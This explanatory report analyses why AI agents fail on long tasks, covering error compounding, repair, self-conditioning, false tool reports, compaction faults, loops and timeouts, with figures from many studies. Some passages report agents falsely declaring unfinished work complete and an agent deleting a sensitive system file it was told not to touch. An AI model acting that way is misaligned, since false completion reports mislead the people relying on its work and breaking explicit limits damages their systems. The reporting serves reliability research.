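A slightly larger calculation includes it. At any time, the agent's work is either correct or wrong. If it is correct, the next step spoils it with probability e. If it is wrong, the next step repairs it with probability r. When c is the chance that the work is correct now, the chance after one more step is:

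c × (1 − e) + (1 − c) × r

This chance, c, stops changing when spoiling and repair balance, so that c × e = (1 − c) × r. Solving for c gives c = r/(r + e).

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the agent spoils correct work at 1% of steps and needs ten steps on average to repair it. The chance that its work is correct settles at 0.1/0.11, or about 91%. It gets close to that level within 50 steps and stays there however long the run lasts. Without repair, the same error rate would leave a 37% chance of success after 100 steps and almost none after 1,000.

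Only the ratio of r to e affects the final level, so doubling the repair rate helps as much as halving the error rate. Extra checking helps only if it increases r by a larger factor than e. *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that asking models to reconsider their answers can make them change correct ones. If more checking doubled r to 0.2 but also doubled e to 0.02, the final level would still be 91%.

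Some mistakes cannot be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending money to the wrong account. Suppose each step also has a probability d of such a mistake, whether or not the work is currently correct. The chance of avoiding all of them is (1 − d)ⁿ, and the overall chance of success is this times the chance from the repair calculation. The last column of the table uses d = 0.001, or one irreversible mistake per 1,000 steps.

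| Steps | 1% errors, no repair | 1% errors with repair | With repair and 0.1% irreversible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 91% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 91% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 91% | 33% |

The success rate still falls towards zero, but much more slowly than without repair, reaching one half after about 600 steps instead of 69. On long runs, irreversible errors cause nearly all of the further decline, although they are only a tenth as common as the others. Preventing every repairable mistake would raise the success rate at 1,000 steps only from 33% to 37%, while preventing the irreversible ones would raise it to 91%. For long jobs, keeping backups and requiring confirmation before any irreversible action can therefore help more than a general improvement in accuracy.

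Repair is another possible reason the hazard appears to fall on longer tasks. In the last column, success drops quickly at first, as repairable mistakes build up, and more slowly once repairs keep pace with new mistakes. A curve fitted to these results would show a falling hazard, even though e, r and d stay constant.

The recovery calculation still simplifies a great deal. It treats all repairable mistakes as equally easy to fix, but an agent may quickly notice a typo that breaks a test and never notice that it has misread the task. It also calculates the chance that the work is correct at a fixed step, while agents decide when to submit. An agent with a reliable checker can do better than 91% by waiting until its work passes.

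### When a mistake leads somewhere unfamiliar

Recovery is harder when a mistake puts an agent in a situation that its training did not cover. Researchers studied this problem long before language-model agents existed, in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. A self-driving car, for example, can learn from recordings of a good driver, but these recordings rarely show a car drifting off the road. If the program makes a small steering error and the car starts to drift, it has few examples of how to get back, so it is likely to make another mistake.

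In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Suppose the program errs with probability ε at each step while it is in situations the expert would have encountered. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it out of those situations, and it then gets every remaining step wrong. A mistake at the first of T steps spoils T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is then at most:

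ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

The limit on the number of wrong steps grows with the square of the job's length. With one error per 1,000 steps, the limit is 0.055 wrong steps on a 10-step job and about 5 on a 100-step job, so a job ten times as long can have roughly 90 times as many wrong steps. If the program always recovered immediately, it would make only ten times as many. The chance of a perfect run is still pⁿ in this example.

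In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, a training method whose name is short for "dataset aggregation". The program acts on its own, and the expert then labels each situation it encountered with the right action. The researchers add these examples to the training data, train the program again and repeat the process. The program therefore learns what to do after its own mistakes.

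With DAgger, total damage grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, instead of T², provided that an expert who took over right after a mistake could always recover with little further damage. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the job even with an expert in control, the damage can still grow with T². Training on the right examples can help an agent repair more of its mistakes, but it can't help the agent undo irreversible ones.

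Language models learn largely from text that people wrote, so their own mistakes can put them in unfamiliar situations. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely in models that answered without a reasoning phase. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its developers reward good results, gives the model experience of its own mistakes, although no expert labels the right action at each step.

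### LeCun's argument that errors doom language models

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the pⁿ calculation to argue against language models in lectures in 2023. These models write one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. LeCun assumed that every token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls exponentially with length. He concluded that this way of generating text was doomed and that developers could not fix it without a major redesign.

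If the assumptions hold, an agent that writes a million tokens during a job would need an error rate below 0.7 per million tokens to have an even chance of success.

One reply is that errors are not spread evenly or independently over the tokens. Most tokens in a program, such as the rest of a variable's name, are nearly certain once the programmer has decided what to do. If an answer of 1,000 tokens contains only 20 real decisions and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it succeeds 82% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate. In METR's results for GPT-5, the same tasks tend to fail every time, so failures are far from independent.

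The other reply is that many errors can be corrected. A model can notice a wrong sentence and correct it in the next one, and an agent can run a test and repair the code that fails. Most of the successful runs in *Failure as a Process* had recovered from an error. In LeCun's formula, an answer that leaves the correct path never returns, which is the same as setting r to zero.

These replies refute the general conclusion, and agents that finish a week's worth of human work refute it in practice. LeCun's formula still applies to errors that an agent can't repair. If these occur at a constant rate, the chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the task, and developers can only slow the decline by making such errors rarer. Results can also be worse than LeCun assumed when one mistake makes the next more likely.

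### What the arithmetic cannot explain

Spreading the same work over several messages instead of sending it in one doubled GPT 5.5's success rate on desktop tasks and halved it on coding tasks. If the error rate per step were fixed, the number of messages should make no difference, so the way the work arrived must have changed the error rate. The formula pⁿ can't be used to predict whether that rate will rise or fall.

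The calculations also set no limit on steps or time, and they don't count timeouts separately. Repairs take steps, so an agent that would eventually fix every mistake can still run out of time. Most failures in *Codoku* ended in timeouts.

Loops don't fit well either. The looping agent in the invented ten-file example made one wrong diagnosis and kept acting on it, rather than making dozens of independent errors. Setting the repair rate to zero in the recovery calculation can describe this, but it doesn't explain why the agent stopped trying anything new.

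Compounding per-step error rates gives a misleading prediction when an agent chooses to stop early. If every step carries a risk, an agent that takes fewer steps should fail less often. The agent that stopped after three of the ten files had made only correct edits, so its measured accuracy per edit would be 100%, even though most of the work was missing.

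## How an early mistake makes later ones more likely

An agent's mistakes stay in its context, and often in its files as well, so one mistake can cause others. This can happen in at least four ways:

- **Imitation.** Language models tend to continue a text in the way it began. A model that sees its own errors in the context may therefore produce more of them.
- **False success.** The agent treats a failed action as done and takes further steps that depend on it.
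- **Wrong foundations.** The agent builds on an incorrect result. In a database example from Wang and colleagues, an early table fails to leave out deleted records, so every later calculation that uses the table comes out too high.
- **Lost information.** The agent no longer has what it would need to notice the mistake, for instance because compaction dropped an early instruction.

The repairs differ too. Clearing the context can stop a model from imitating its errors, but it won't correct the database table.

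### A running total with planted errors

The clearest evidence of imitation comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). In its task, the prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. The model receives one word at a time, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both words is 57. The words serve as the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so the model needs no planning or outside knowledge and only has to carry out the steps. Each word and reply counts as one step here, though the paper's term is "turn".

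Seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters attempted the task without reasoning before they answered. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first step. But within 15 steps, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. In separate tests, models could look up numbers or add pairs of them almost perfectly over long sequences, but they made mistakes when they had to do both while keeping a running total.

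Accuracy on individual steps also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so carried-forward errors could not explain the decline. The two likely explanations left were that the context was getting longer or that the model was imitating the errors in it.

To separate the effect of context length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's previous answers with totals, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at step 100. When the history is entirely correct, any decline in accuracy since the first step must come from the length of the context. If accuracy falls further when a history of the same length contains more errors, the errors caused the additional drop.

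Accuracy at step 100 was below its initial level even with a correct history, and it dropped further as the share of planted errors rose. This further drop is called self-conditioning.

Larger models stayed much more accurate as tasks got longer. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at step 100 when the history was correct, but errors planted in the history still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, which is harmful when the pattern is a series of wrong answers.

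Reasoning before answering removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at step 100 stayed about the same whatever the share of planted errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training that rewarded correct answers may have weakened the models' tendency to continue a text as it began. The setup also deleted the reasoning from earlier steps, which may also have helped by making the models reason afresh at each step.

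Asking a model to think step by step did not work as well. Gemma3 models given this instruction still made more mistakes when the history contained more errors. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers also had to invent the faulty reasoning behind each planted error.

### More mistakes, but just as many perfect runs

Self-conditioning can't cause an agent's first mistake, because the agent has no earlier mistake to imitate. It therefore doesn't affect the chance of a perfect run, which the pⁿ formula calculates.

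Suppose a model makes mistakes at 1% of steps until its first mistake and at 5% of steps afterwards. Over 100 steps, its chance of making no mistakes is 37%, the same as if the rate stayed at 1% throughout. But an average of 36.6 steps come after the first mistake, so the expected number of mistakes rises from 1 to 0.63 + 0.05 × 36.6, or about 2.5.

Each run counted as failed from its first mistake, so something other than self-conditioning must have caused Qwen3-32B's early failures. Self-conditioning matters more in tasks where the agent can still recover or earn partial credit, because it adds new mistakes while the agent is trying to repair old ones.

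### Beyond arithmetic

Sinha and colleagues also reviewed labelled failures from three older agent tests. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of research questions, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online store, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text version of household chores. These estimates are loose because they include agents that kept rewording the same search and agents that misjudged their own progress, and either could happen without the agent imitating its earlier mistakes.

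*Pigeonholing* (2026) later found a similar effect on other kinds of question. Models performed 10% to 62% worse, averaged across subjects, when the context contained mistakes. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, the researchers picked the wrong answers in the context at random. The models would not necessarily have made these mistakes themselves, but they often repeated them, and the effect grew with the number of mistakes. Seeing an answer in the context also made the models more confident, even when it was wrong. A model's performance without the mistakes poorly predicted how much they affected it.

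*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the same Qwen3 models as Sinha and colleagues, so it doesn't show whether newer models behave differently, but it does help locate the weakness. The models could keep a simple counter correct by writing it down and adding one at every step, but they lost track of a running total that required a lookup and a two-digit addition. Inserting blocks of text into the context harmed their counting far more than their performance on the small task at each step.

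Reasoning gave models little protection from their earlier mistakes when Laban and colleagues split instructions into pieces, probably because of the kind of mistake involved. A wrong total doesn't change the next number a model has to add, but a wrong guess about what the user wants can look like part of the task, and the model may reason carefully from it to a wrong answer.

### Wrong conclusions that models never revisit

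*TurnBench-MS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens after a model draws a wrong conclusion, using a code-breaking game adapted from the board game Turing Machine. The model has to find a three-digit code. Between four and six checkers each apply a hidden rule, such as whether the second digit equals the third. The model proposes a code, can test it against up to three checkers, and uses the results to work out the rules. Because the true rules are known, the researchers could compare them with the conclusions in the model's written reasoning.

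The study tracked each first wrong conclusion about a checker to the end of the game. The table gives the results for the four strongest models.

| Model | First errors never corrected | First errors never revisited | Games won with an uncorrected error | Games won with no errors or all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 53% | 35% | 32% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87% | 55% | 13% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 72% | 13% | 95% |
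| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 86% | 8% | 91% |

In most of the uncorrected cases, the model never stated another conclusion about that checker, rather than defending its first one against new evidence. The true share is probably somewhat lower than the table suggests, because the language model used to extract the conclusions missed 13.7% of them in a manual check.

Models also seemed less likely to correct an error the longer it lasted. In the first round after a mistake, a model that stated a new conclusion was wrong about 65% to 70% of the time. Among models that kept being wrong, the figure approached 100% by the fifth round. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as models losing the ability to recover from an error. But part of the rise could come from selection, as with the falling hazard rates in time-horizon data. The easier errors get corrected early, so those left by round five are mostly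 ones that were hard to correct from the start.

The models date from 2024 to spring 2025. They also get no message in the game when they reach a wrong conclusion. Agents that work with a computer often do get such messages, and most successful runs in *Failure as a Process* included a recovery from an error.

### False reports of success and failure

An agent usually learns whether an action worked from the message a tool returns. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, measured what happens when that message is false. They used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps in which agents complete requests by writing code. They stopped runs on 65 tasks just after the agent first changed the apps' data, and saved the state of the database.

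Each saved point had four versions. The change was either present in the database or missing, and the tool's message reported either success or failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then tried to finish the tasks in 1,040 total runs. The table shows how often they completed the whole task.

| State of the database | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 28% | 45% |
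| Change present | 49% | 38% |

A false report of success lowered the completion rate by 17 points compared with a true report of failure. A false report of failure lowered it by about 10 points, partly because agents repeated work that had already succeeded. In tasks where the change added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, but in only 4% after a true report of success.

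The agents did not believe every message. After a false report of success, they sent the same request again in 53% of runs, compared with 10% after a true one. They may have noticed that the change was missing when they looked at the data later.

Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the test with six more models. For six of the eight models tested, a report of success was clearly more helpful when it was true. The failure message also stated explicitly that no data had changed, so some of the effect could come from its wording.

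False reports like these may be rare. In the original AppWorld runs, all 72 changes that the tools reported as successful had taken effect. A more common problem is that the agent successfully saves the wrong thing. On AgentCE-Bench, agents fill in a plan by looking up the right value for each slot. In 393 of the 1,074 runs that agents declared finished, the plan contained a wrong value that a tool had correctly confirmed as saved.

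### Longer tasks and sudden drops

If mistakes cause further mistakes, success rates should fall faster as tasks get longer than they would with a constant error rate. Wang and colleagues looked for such drops with HORIZON, a test that lengthens tasks in controlled stages, either by adding steps the agent cannot skip or by joining several independent tasks into one. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet failed in 1,995 of 3,132 attempts at web browsing, operating-system commands, database queries and tasks for simulated robot arms.

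Success dropped sharply in all four areas, but at different task lengths. Web agents failed after only a small extension, while agents working with databases and operating systems failed only after longer ones. Among the declines with exact figures, the steepest was on the robot tasks, where the GPT model's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and 7% at the next three lengths. If each extension had added one independent task as hard as the first, the rate would have fallen only to 86%, 79% and 74%.

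This is weak evidence that the robot agents' early mistakes made later ones more likely. The agents wrote the whole plan before the simulator ran any of it, so they could not misread the result of an action or imitate a failed one. A more likely explanation is that longer plans are harder to write. In the web and operating-system tests, Wang and colleagues chose starting tasks that GPT-5-mini had already solved. Some of those successes may have been lucky, which would make the first drop look larger than it was.

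HORIZON sorts failures into seven causes: problems with the environment, misunderstood instructions, false assumptions, planning errors, forgetting, memory limits and the accumulation of earlier errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. Their results don't show this directly, because the charts break failures down by area, and in the appendix also by model, but not by task length. Planning errors caused 95% of failures on the robot tasks and 37% on the operating-system tasks, but that difference could have many causes besides length.

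Accumulated errors make up only 0.1% of the failures on operating-system tasks, which is about one run, and none of the failures on other tasks. Compounding is probably much more common than that, because the categories overlap. One of the paper's examples of accumulated errors is an agent that overlooks a failed command and issues others that depend on it, and it gives almost the same example for environment problems. If each failure is labelled by what started it, few will be labelled as accumulated errors.

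It is also unclear which models produced these failures, because the text names GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, but an appendix chart gives the same counts for the older GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Missing instructions and ignored instructions

HORIZON distinguishes two ways in which an agent can break an earlier instruction. In the first, the instruction is no longer in the context. For example, an agent working on file permissions may lose an early notice about who owns which files when the harness cuts off the oldest messages. In the second, the instruction is still in the context but the agent doesn't apply it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was told not to modify sensitive system files and later ran a script that deleted one.

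They call the first problem a memory limitation and the second catastrophic forgetting, although their longer definition of forgetting also mentions limited context windows. A developer can tell the two apart by checking whether the instruction was in the prompt at the step where the agent broke it.

Memory limits caused 18% of the GPT model's failures but only 2% of the Claude model's. A larger context window or a better summary should help with these failures, but not when an agent overlooks information already in its context. Where an instruction appears can affect whether the agent overlooks it. In experiments by Laban and colleagues, repeating all the requirements in a final message helped GPT-4o more than repeating the earlier ones in every message. If breaking an instruction would do serious harm, the harness can enforce it, for example by refusing to delete protected files.

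### When compaction fails

A fault in the harness can make an agent lose information. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the development of T1, a model from the Chinese company Tencent for long command-line jobs. In one training campaign, the harness asked for summaries that were too long for the available context, so 98.3% of attempts to summarise the full history failed. When an attempt failed, the harness kept only a short fragment of the history.

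The agents repeated work they had already completed. The average run grew from 22 to 30 steps, and more runs reached their time limits. If runs were classified by how they ended, these would count as timeouts, although the cause was lost memory. A larger time budget might have let some of the agents finish, but they would still have wasted steps repeating work.

The size of the effect is uncertain because there was no otherwise identical campaign with working summaries for comparison. Longer runs aren't always a bad sign, since the average number of steps roughly doubled in the main T1 training run while the model's test results improved. Yang and colleagues therefore advise checking what agents remember after compaction before penalising them for long runs. A penalty might shorten the runs without restoring the missing history.

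### Reasoning and self-checks

Reasoning before each action is the remedy for imitation with the strongest evidence. It removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models and let models do far more work in a single reply. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432. Most current agents reason before they act, so imitation of this simple kind may now be a smaller problem than it was in 2025.

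Asking a model to check its own earlier work gave mixed results. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total at every step and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes during the checks.

### Removing errors from the history

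Another approach is to remove earlier mistakes from the model's context. Sinha and colleagues did this with a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent steps. Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer when the window was shorter. The method suits this task because the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier steps. An agent repairing software would soon lose its instructions, because they would fall outside the window.

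A harness could instead rewrite the history as if the mistake had never happened. Pakhomov and colleagues tested this on AgentCE-Bench. They took 319 runs in which the agent had saved a wrong value by about the two-thirds point, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. The wrong value stayed in the plan in every version, and only the history changed. The researchers measured how many of the next few unfinished or incorrect slots ended up right.

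| Change to the history | Slots filled correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Added note with no useful content | 51% |
| Added note that identifies the error and gives the correct value | 66% |
| Wrong action rewritten as if the agent had saved the correct value | 44% |

The agents did worse when the harness rewrote the history to show the correct value than when it left the mistake visible. They may have treated the corrected slot as finished and not gone back to it. That can't fully explain the drop, because most of the loss occurred in other slots, and Pakhomov and colleagues don't know why.

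This seems to conflict with the running-total experiment, where a correct history improved accuracy. In that experiment, the total existed only in the conversation, so correcting the text corrected the work. An agent's mistakes can also be in a file or database, which editing the conversation doesn't change. A harness that removes a failed step from the history should therefore also undo the step's effects. Some systems do this by restoring both the context and the environment to an earlier point.

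The note's 15-point gain also has limited practical use. About three-quarters of it came from the slot the note named, and a harness usually doesn't know the correct value. A note that pointed out the error without giving the correct value had no clear effect.

### Starting again with a summary

A harness can also start a fresh context with a written summary of the task and the work so far. The best evidence that a fresh start can help comes from tool-free conversations in *TurnFlow* and in Laban and colleagues' work, where models often did better when they got everything in one new message.

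In both experiments, the new message contained the user's own words. An agent's summary is harder to write, because it also has to record which actions succeeded, what the agent has already tried and which files it has changed. If the summary wrongly lists a step as done, the next context starts with that error. The T1 campaign shows what can happen when most of this information is missing, but it doesn't show how much a good summary helps.

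A direct test could use the saved states from Pakhomov and colleagues. One group of agents would continue with the full history, and another would start from the same files with only a summary of that history. Any difference in their results would come from the difference in context.

### Checking the result of each action

The AppWorld results suggest that agents should check the environment after important actions. An agent can read a record back from the database to see whether the change was made, whatever the tool reported. The 17-point gap between a false report of success and a true report of failure roughly indicates how much this check helps when a change has silently failed. When the change has worked, the check only adds a step.

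The check also has to compare the result with what the task requires. In the 393 AgentCE-Bench runs that ended with a confirmed wrong value, reading the value back would only have shown that the tool had saved it. In the invented ten-file example, the agent that typed 3,000 instead of 30,000 could reopen file seven and find what it had written. It would catch the mistake only by comparing that number with the 30 seconds the program is supposed to wait.

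## Why agents run until the limit

A timeout doesn't show whether an agent was stuck or making progress. In the ten-file example, one agent kept undoing and redoing the same edit until it reached step 100. An agent that repaired nine files and ran out of steps on the tenth would also count as having timed out. Only the second agent would have finished with a larger step budget, because the first would have stayed in its loop.

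### Six behaviours behind the same ending

At least six kinds of behaviour can use up a budget, and each leaves a different record.

| Behaviour | Actions in the record | Results in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Slow but steady progress | New actions that build on earlier ones | More of the task is correct as the run goes on |
| Exact repetition | The same tool call with the same arguments | The same result each time |
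| A failed plan in new words | Reworded reasoning or slightly altered commands | The same error, or no change in the work |
| Wavering | Switches between approaches before any of them gets a proper test | Several half-built attempts |
| Endless checking | Mostly reading files and running tests | The work stays as it was |
| Waiting on a stuck command | One command, then a long gap | Nothing until the command or the run times out |

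Exact repetition is the easiest reason for reaching the limit to spot, and slow progress is the hardest, because an agent trying variations on a bad idea can also fill its log with new commands. Agents that redo finished work after failed compaction can look productive too. The state of the work is a better guide than the commands. If a partial score kept rising until the limit, the agent was slow, but if it stopped rising halfway, the agent was probably stuck.

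Whether a stuck command causes a timeout depends on the kind of budget. *Timely Machine* (2026) notes that a run's duration is the time the model spends generating text plus the time its tools take. An agent that waits 40 minutes for a frozen program uses up much of a time budget but hardly any of a token budget. If the model generates thousands of tokens during a long delay, the cause is excessive internal reasoning rather than a stuck command.

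### Ninety minutes at the command line

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, published in July 2026 and revised in October, shows how common timeouts can be. Its 46 tasks include repairing a program that analyses climate data, reproducing experiments from published papers and playing video games through text commands. Each of 17 models attempted every task once, with a limit of 90 minutes per run. The grader scores each part of a task from 0 to 1 and averages the scores, usually with equal weight. A run counts as solving the task if its average is at least 0.95.

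The models solved the task in 50 of the 782 runs. Grok 4.5 did best, solving 13 of 46 tasks. Another 491 runs earned partial credit, and 241 scored below 0.05.

Of the 660 unsolved runs, 518 (about 79%) timed out. The agent stopped on its own in another 124 (19%), and the remaining 3% ended in software errors.

These counts cover 660 unsolved runs, but the test's totals of 50 successes in 782 runs leave 732. The breakdown probably omits two of the strongest models, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper's conclusion still refers to 15 models, and the 15 models other than these two made 690 attempts and solved 30, which leaves 660. Depending on how those two models' 72 failures ended, timeouts made up between 71% and 81% of all failures.

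Hy3, a Tencent model, had a recorded average of 176 minutes per run despite the 90-minute limit. Either the recorded time includes something besides the agent's work, or the limit didn't apply equally to every run.

Runs that timed out were rarely close to success. Their average score ranged from 0.10 to 0.35, depending on the model. But a low score doesn't prove that an agent was stuck, since an agent working steadily at a third of the necessary speed would also score about 0.33 at the limit. The paper suggests that reducing redundant exploration and repeated checks would help, but it doesn't count how often either occurred. Saving a copy of the environment every ten minutes and grading the copies afterwards would show when each agent stopped making progress.

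The timeout rate also reflects how the developers built the test. They repeatedly ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with a 90-minute budget and adjusted the tasks until they were hard but still solvable in principle. Some tasks have no natural end that the agent can reach, such as a chess game against a far stronger program, scored by how long the agent survives. A timeout on these tasks doesn't necessarily mean that anything went wrong.

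The paper counts 14 of the 124 early exits as false finishes, but it uses the term only for runs that scored at least 0.75. Many of the other 110 agents may also have declared unfinished work complete. Seven of the 14 false finishes came from seven different models working on the same set of legal questions. They stopped with about 20 minutes left and scores between 0.80 and 0.87, so the task may have contributed as much as the models did.

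Models differed widely in how much they had done before stopping. Kimi K2.7 Code's early exits averaged 0.51, while those of its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, averaged 0.11. Kimi K2.6 stopped with nearly all the work remaining, so a longer time limit would not have helped in those runs.

### One model looped and the other gave up

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* records how runs ended but not what agents did during them. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026), a study by government AI institutes, gives figures for both. It compared two unnamed open models on two sets of computer tasks, one much harder than the other, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

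The researchers used simple rules to find loops in the logs. They counted an agent as repeating itself if it made the same tool call with identical arguments at least three times in a row. They counted its reasoning as stagnant if two successive pieces of reasoning had a Jaccard similarity (what two texts have in common divided by everything that appears in either) above 75%. To find abandonment, they looked for runs in which the agent used a "give up" command or said it could not continue.

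| Behaviour | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Same tool call three times in a row, share of runs | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Stagnant reasoning, share of runs | 55.3% | 3.6% |
| Explicit abandonment, share of failed runs | Below 10% | About 40% |
| Token limit reached, share of failed runs on the harder tasks | About 81% | 19% |

Model E mostly kept trying the same ideas, while Model F more often gave up. Seah and colleagues noticed that Model F's repetition often came just before it gave up, so the two behaviours can be stages of the same failure. The difference in persistence mainly affected the cost and had little effect on success on the harder tasks, where both models succeeded in roughly a tenth of attempts.

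Failed runs averaged 133 messages, while successful ones averaged 28. An agent stops once it solves a task but may continue to the limit if it can't, so failed runs would be longer even if the agents never looped, and the gap doesn't show that length caused the failures. However, a language model's scan of the logs suggests that difficulty changed how the agents behaved. On hard tasks, both models were much more likely to repeat actions, fixate on one approach or waver between several.

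The rules can misclassify runs. One of the report's examples of repetition is an agent that typed "head north" into a program three times. If the agent moved each time, it was making progress, but the rule still counts this as repetition because it ignores the results. The reasoning rule catches plans that reuse most of the same words, but it could miss an agent that restates a failed plan in different words.

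In another example, the surrounding software turned an attempt to give up into a loop. An agent concluded that the system was not responding and called the command for giving up. The run continued, and at the next step the agent gave the same explanation and made the same call. Under the rule, this counted as stagnant reasoning, although the agent was trying to stop.

Some of the failures may have been reasonable responses to a faulty environment. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions gave the wrong extension for a file. A keyword search found signs of technical problems in 40% of Model F's failed runs and 13% of Model E's. The true share of environment faults may be lower, because the keywords included "timeout", which can also appear when an agent's own program runs too long.

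### Loops built into the software

A model that repeats a failed command is making a mistake, but it can keep doing so until the harness stops it. Hou and colleagues looked for agent software with no effective limit. They found their 68 confirmed faults by reading code rather than watching agents loop. The faults show where an endless run is possible, but the study didn't measure how often one happens.

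The most common fault, found in 17 of the 68 cases, was retrying after an error without a limit on attempts. In one project, the software asks a model for a plan and tries to convert the reply into a structured form. If the conversion fails, it discards the error and asks again, so the model gets no information about what to change. If the model made the same formatting mistake every time, the loop would never end.

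Another 16 cases involved unlimited tool calls. Whenever the model returns an empty reply, an example assistant from NVIDIA adds an instruction to respond with real output and calls the model again. Each retry makes the prompt longer and more expensive. In 14 other cases, several agents could exchange messages with no limit on the number of turns.

Many of these programs have a condition that ends the cycle, such as the model no longer requesting tools. Hou and colleagues don't count this as a limit, because it depends on the model behaving as the developer expected. A stuck model is the least likely to meet such a condition.

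A step limit can also fail to limit the whole run if it applies only to each attempt. Suppose an agent may take ten steps per attempt, and the software around it restarts it whenever a checker rejects the result. The total number of steps is then unlimited. Allowing at most five attempts would cap the total at 50 steps.

The design is at fault if nothing in the software would ever stop the cycle, even if today's model always stops in time. The model is at fault if the software has a working limit and the model uses up its budget repeating an action that keeps failing. Both may have been at fault with the agent that could not give up. The model had little reason to expect a different result from the same call, but the harness should have ended the run the first time.

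### When a larger budget helps

*WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, September 2026) tests how much of the failure at a step limit comes from the limit itself. It has 1,600 everyday office tasks in seven languages, such as updating a spreadsheet from a delivery note and writing to a colleague about it. The reference solutions take two to five actions, not counting switches between programs, and agents were allowed 30 steps. A run succeeds if the result is right and no unrelated file has changed.

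Weaker models reached the limit far more often than stronger ones, partly because they wasted more steps on invalid actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in 10% of runs, GPT-5 in 17%, and EuroLLM-9B, a small European model, in 58%. EuroLLM-9B produced about five invalid actions per task, compared with 0.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Ranaldi and colleagues then reran six models with limits from 10 to 50 steps. The last column of the table shows the gain between 30 and 50 steps divided by the share of runs that had reached the 30-step limit. This is roughly the fraction of those runs that only needed more time.

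| Model | Success with 10 steps | With 30 steps | With 50 steps | Runs that reached the 30-step limit | Gain as a share of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.4% | 49.2% | 49.5% | 10% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.3% | 38.6% | 39.5% | 17% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21.6% | 34.6% | 36.0% | 25% | 6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.2% | 24.1% | 26.0% | 34% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1% | 12.5% | 13.7% | 52% | 2% |
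| EuroLLM-9B | 5.2% | 10.8% | 11.9% | 58% | 2% |

Raising the limit from 10 to 30 steps helped every model and doubled the success rate of the weakest two. Raising it to 50 barely helped. Even the models that gained most had a net gain of only about one success for every 18 runs that had reached the 30-step limit. These gains come from comparing separate runs, so chance affects them, and longer runs also gave agents more opportunities to damage unrelated files.

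The agents used the extra steps mostly for more inspections and unproductive edits. In a manual review of 400 failures, the main problem in 19% was that the agent kept reading the same file without acting on it, even though the prompt included a warning that reading a file twice was wasteful.

Seah and colleagues found a similar ceiling. Model E reached the token limit in most of its failed runs on the harder tasks, but doubling its budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes, so the limit was not why those runs failed. Both models had passed the point of diminishing returns before one million tokens.

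A developer can find this point without testing every budget separately. Seah and colleagues ran the agents with a large budget and recorded how many tokens each successful run used. They then estimated the success rate at a smaller limit by counting only the successes that fit within it. For example, if nine of ten successes used 500,000 tokens or fewer, a limit of 500,000 would keep those nine. The method assumes that agents would behave the same way under the smaller limit, which may not hold if they know the limit.

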